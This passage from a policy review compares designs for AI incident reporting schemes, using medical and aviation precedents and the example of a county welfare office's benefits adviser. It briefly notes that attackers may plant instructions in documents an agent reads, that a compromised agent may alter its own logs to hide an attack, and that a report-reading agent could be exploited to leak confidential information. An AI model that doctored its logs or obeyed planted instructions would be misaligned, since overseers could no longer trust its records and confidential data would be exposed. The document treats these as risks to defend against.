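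| Dixon and Frase | Companies must report certain incidents; others may report | An independent body outside the company | Privacy rules suited to each sector; the main aim is accountability |
| Dai and colleagues | End users and others the system affects | The developer, the operator or an outsider | Depends on who runs the scheme |
| Longpre and colleagues | Anyone | Whichever recipients the reporter chooses | The reporter can stay anonymous, and the form stores nothing centrally |

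### Where they disagree

A reporting duty that falls only on developers works only if they hear about failures. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues for using operators as a source of this information, because their records may reveal failures that developers did not anticipate in their own evaluations.

The scope of the duty is also in dispute. Sidhu and colleagues note that Dixon and Frase have since called for mandatory reports of every incident, however minor, and of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a duty limited to severe harm would cover very few of them.

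Dixon and Frase cite New York hospitals as evidence that a duty to report produces more reports. From 1998 to 2003, the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, because the voluntary system asked for events that led to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. They also credit the mandatory data with making surgery safer. Hospitals adopted new protocols in 2001, and procedures on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a fall that small could be due to chance.

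Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari that measured harm instead of reports. When US states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices. A duty to report AI mistakes might have less effect, because they are harder to define than data breaches.

Dixon and Frase object to schemes that send reports only to the companies, because the public then never learns of the harm. But people tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European poll of consumers who had problems with a product, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A scheme that relied only on reports to government would probably miss most of the problems people notice. Wei and Heim conclude that developers and the companies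 that serve end users should both have reporting channels.

The deepest disagreement is over protecting reporters from punishment. Wei and Heim compared nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its failures and hold companies to account. People who expect a fine are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes. The best-known system built for learning is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs the system and removes the reporters' identities, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

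NASA's aviation reporting system is hard to copy. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective, so a trusted recipient is evidently not enough to make such a system succeed. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have, because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Operators might be more willing, since most of them don't compete with the developer and want it to fix the model.

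A duty to report can coexist with protection for the reporter. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) suggest that the AI Act take an approach similar to the European Union's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and de-identified reports.

### Models change and have no single purpose

A tablet sold today is almost identical to one sold last year, so drug analysts can add up reports over many years. A developer may replace a model every few months, and an operator can rewrite the model's instructions in an afternoon. If operators send 24 reports of one fault in a year, spread evenly over 12 versions, each version has two reports, one fewer than the usual minimum for a statistical flag. Slow discovery makes this worse. A developer that updates every two months would have replaced the model three times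 in the six months before the mother in the benefits example learned of the error.

Medical devices change too, and manufacturers deal with this by recording lots and software versions. An AI report can remain useful after the model version it describes is retired, because the developer can rerun the saved case on each new version to check whether the fault remains. If it does, analysts have good reason to pool reports from different versions. This requires reporters to identify the version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the user's location and the service used to access the model. Most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

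The list of events that companies must report will also need revising as models change. Gailmard and colleagues recommend regular reviews and expiry dates, and cite California, which amended its data breach law to cover new kinds of sensitive information such as biometric identifiers.

A second difficulty is that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so no single standard defines a malfunction. But the operator's product usually has a definite purpose. The benefits adviser is supposed to apply the county's rules, so a caseworker can tell when it has failed. Doctors also prescribe drugs for uses that no regulator has approved, and the manufacturer still has to report the resulting harm.

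Reports of the same weakness are harder to bring together when they come from many fields. Gailmard and colleagues propose sending reports of AI failures to the agency that already oversees each sector, with cross-references between agencies. Dixon and Frase warned that a similar recommendation from a US advisory committee could leave gaps between agencies where incidents are missed. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 agencies, which gives this concern some support. If a model overlooks exceptions in welfare, tax and insurance rules, the reports may go to different agencies, with none receiving all three kinds.

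### Harm that nobody notices

A patient with a rash knows that something has happened, but the mother who received the wrong answer did not. Some harm from AI is also spread so thinly that no single case seems worth reporting. Gailmard and colleagues accept that their system would work only if people recognised the events. Sidhu and colleagues add that companies may be unable to detect some diffuse harms unless the affected people come forward.

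Reports can't solve this in medicine either, and the best answer is to check random samples of tasks as well. Reports are still worth collecting because people catch failures that software misses. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure covers only detected incidents, so it doesn't show how many went undetected.

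Widespread harm also makes incidents difficult to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one failure repeated across many deployments is one incident or many. A scheme could avoid the choice by giving each fault a number and recording every case under it.

### Faults in the operator's own work

The medical model seems to fit least well when the operator has built most of the product. An agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, is an extreme case because it may use a dozen tools and several models. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about security incidents involving agents. A tool may malfunction, an attacker may plant instructions in a document, or the operator may manage the agent's access badly. The failure may also arise from the way components interact, even if each works as designed. A developer could reasonably object that operators would be sending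 it reports of their own bugs.

Under device law, hospitals report problems without establishing the cause, and they include user error. Operator error may be worth reporting for AI too, because if fifty welfare offices write the same faulty instruction, the developer's guidance may be to blame. Asking operators to rerun the task with plain instructions before reporting would filter out many of their own mistakes, but any extra step discourages people from reporting. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, they found the same conflict between reporters, who wanted a simple form, and recipients, who wanted detail. Existing forms have between 7 and 53 fields. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires six and offers up to 30. It's unclear how many reports would concern the operator's own work, so the case for accepting them all rests on the analogy with devices.

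### Customers' data and legal risk

An operator's report may reveal its customers' details, its instructions and its mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company solely to force confidential information into the report it must then file. They distinguish the evidence a company needs to store from the part it should disclose, and suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of a written account. Categories would be enough for a regulator's statistics, but an engineer couldn't reproduce the failure from them. The welfare office could send categories to the regulator and give the developer a test case that reproduces the failure with invented personal details.

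Legal protection varies widely among the 11 US reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare. The aviation system protects reporters from civil liability and from action by the regulator, and the drug and device systems shield health professionals who report voluntarily. California's data breach scheme has no liability protection, and the AI Incident Database has no formal protection. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for a court case. The survey measured physicians' intentions, and it applies to AI operators only by analogy.

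Such protection could hurt the people the failure harmed. If a court can't see the welfare office's report, the mother may struggle to prove that the office knew about the error. A law could protect the report but leave the underlying logs available as evidence. That would help her only if the logs still existed, and Wei and Heim warn that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

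### False and malicious reports

A few reports are enough to trigger a statistical flag, so a rival with three accounts could raise a false alarm about a new model. Dai and colleagues compare this danger to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with hostile reviews.

Operators are easier to verify than anonymous members of the public, because the developer knows who its customers are. It can ask for the conversation's identifier and rerun the case. But someone could provoke a real failure with a question that no ordinary user would ask. The rerun would confirm the failure, and the developer might badly overestimate how often it occurs.

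AI agents add problems that medicine doesn't have. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a compromised agent may alter its own logs so that the report omits the attack. If a developer used an agent to read incoming reports, an attacker might also exploit that agent to extract confidential information. The researchers drew these plausible risks from expert opinion and computer security, and they treat defences against them as an open research question.

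### Reports that the developer ignores

In 2020 and 2021 the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. The recommendation system was responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and users who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. Dai and colleagues describe this as a success in gathering evidence, but concede that a developer doesn't have to act on such findings.

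Device law requires the manufacturer to investigate reported failures. Without such a law for AI, an operator could ask for a contract that sets a deadline for the developer to reply, though a county welfare office has less bargaining power than a large bank. Public pressure sometimes works as well. The FairFare project collected pay data from rideshare drivers, and its statistics helped them organise and influenced legislation.

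A duty to answer each report would not by itself lead a company to fix a problem that recurs across reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from it. They contrast it with the vaccine reporting system VAERS, whose staff continually look for unusual numbers of similar reports. Whoever runs an AI reporting scheme should decide in advance which findings will lead to which action.

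### Three routes for the benefits adviser's report

The welfare office could send its report on the miscounted disability payments directly to the developer, to an independent body like ECRI or NASA's aviation safety reporting system, or to a regulator that forwards it.

If the office reports directly to the developer, the developer can start rerunning the case the same day, but other operators may never hear about the failure. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

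An independent body could remove the county's name, rerun the case on several developers' models and warn every operator that applies similar rules. It would need money and staff, and Dai and colleagues note that many outside auditing projects depend on foundation funding and disappear. A central collection of unfixed faults would also attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by keeping no central copies, so its recipients have to look for the patterns themselves.

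A regulator could forward operators' reports to developers automatically, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does with reports of pollution and railway accidents. If officials read each report first, a backlog could build up, as it did at the FDA in the 1990s. The regulator could also require developers to reply and to disclose how much people use each model. But operators may be less frank with an agency that can punish them, and Wei and Heim observe that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad.

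| | Direct to the developer | Independent body | Regulator that forwards | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest | Slower if it investigates first | Fast if automatic, otherwise slow | Reasoning, plus the FDA's backlog |
| Candour | Good for routine faults, weaker if the office fears blame | Probably best, if operators trust it | Probably worst without legal protection | Analogy with aviation and rail, and surveys of doctors |
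| Confidentiality | Depends on the contract | Can hide the sender, but must guard its files | Depends on the law | Analogy; nobody has compared the routes for AI |
| Sharing between operators | Up to the developer | Can warn customers of every developer | Can order warnings, if the law allows | Evidence of little sharing by developers; the rest is analogy |
| Use for rates | Developer has usage figures, but outsiders can't check them | Needs usage figures from developers | Can demand usage figures, if the law allows | Arithmetic; all three also need a reporting fraction from samples |

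The office could combine the routes by sending the full case to the developer and a version without names to the independent body. A regulator would receive only reports of severe events and the developers' usage figures. The developer could begin a repair at once but couldn't keep the fault from everyone else. With a form like FLARE-AI's, sending the second copy would take almost no extra work, and several of the organisations on the form's distribution list have committed to receiving reports through it. Longpre and colleagues have tested prototypes with security researchers, but have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more failures or helps recipients deal with them faster.
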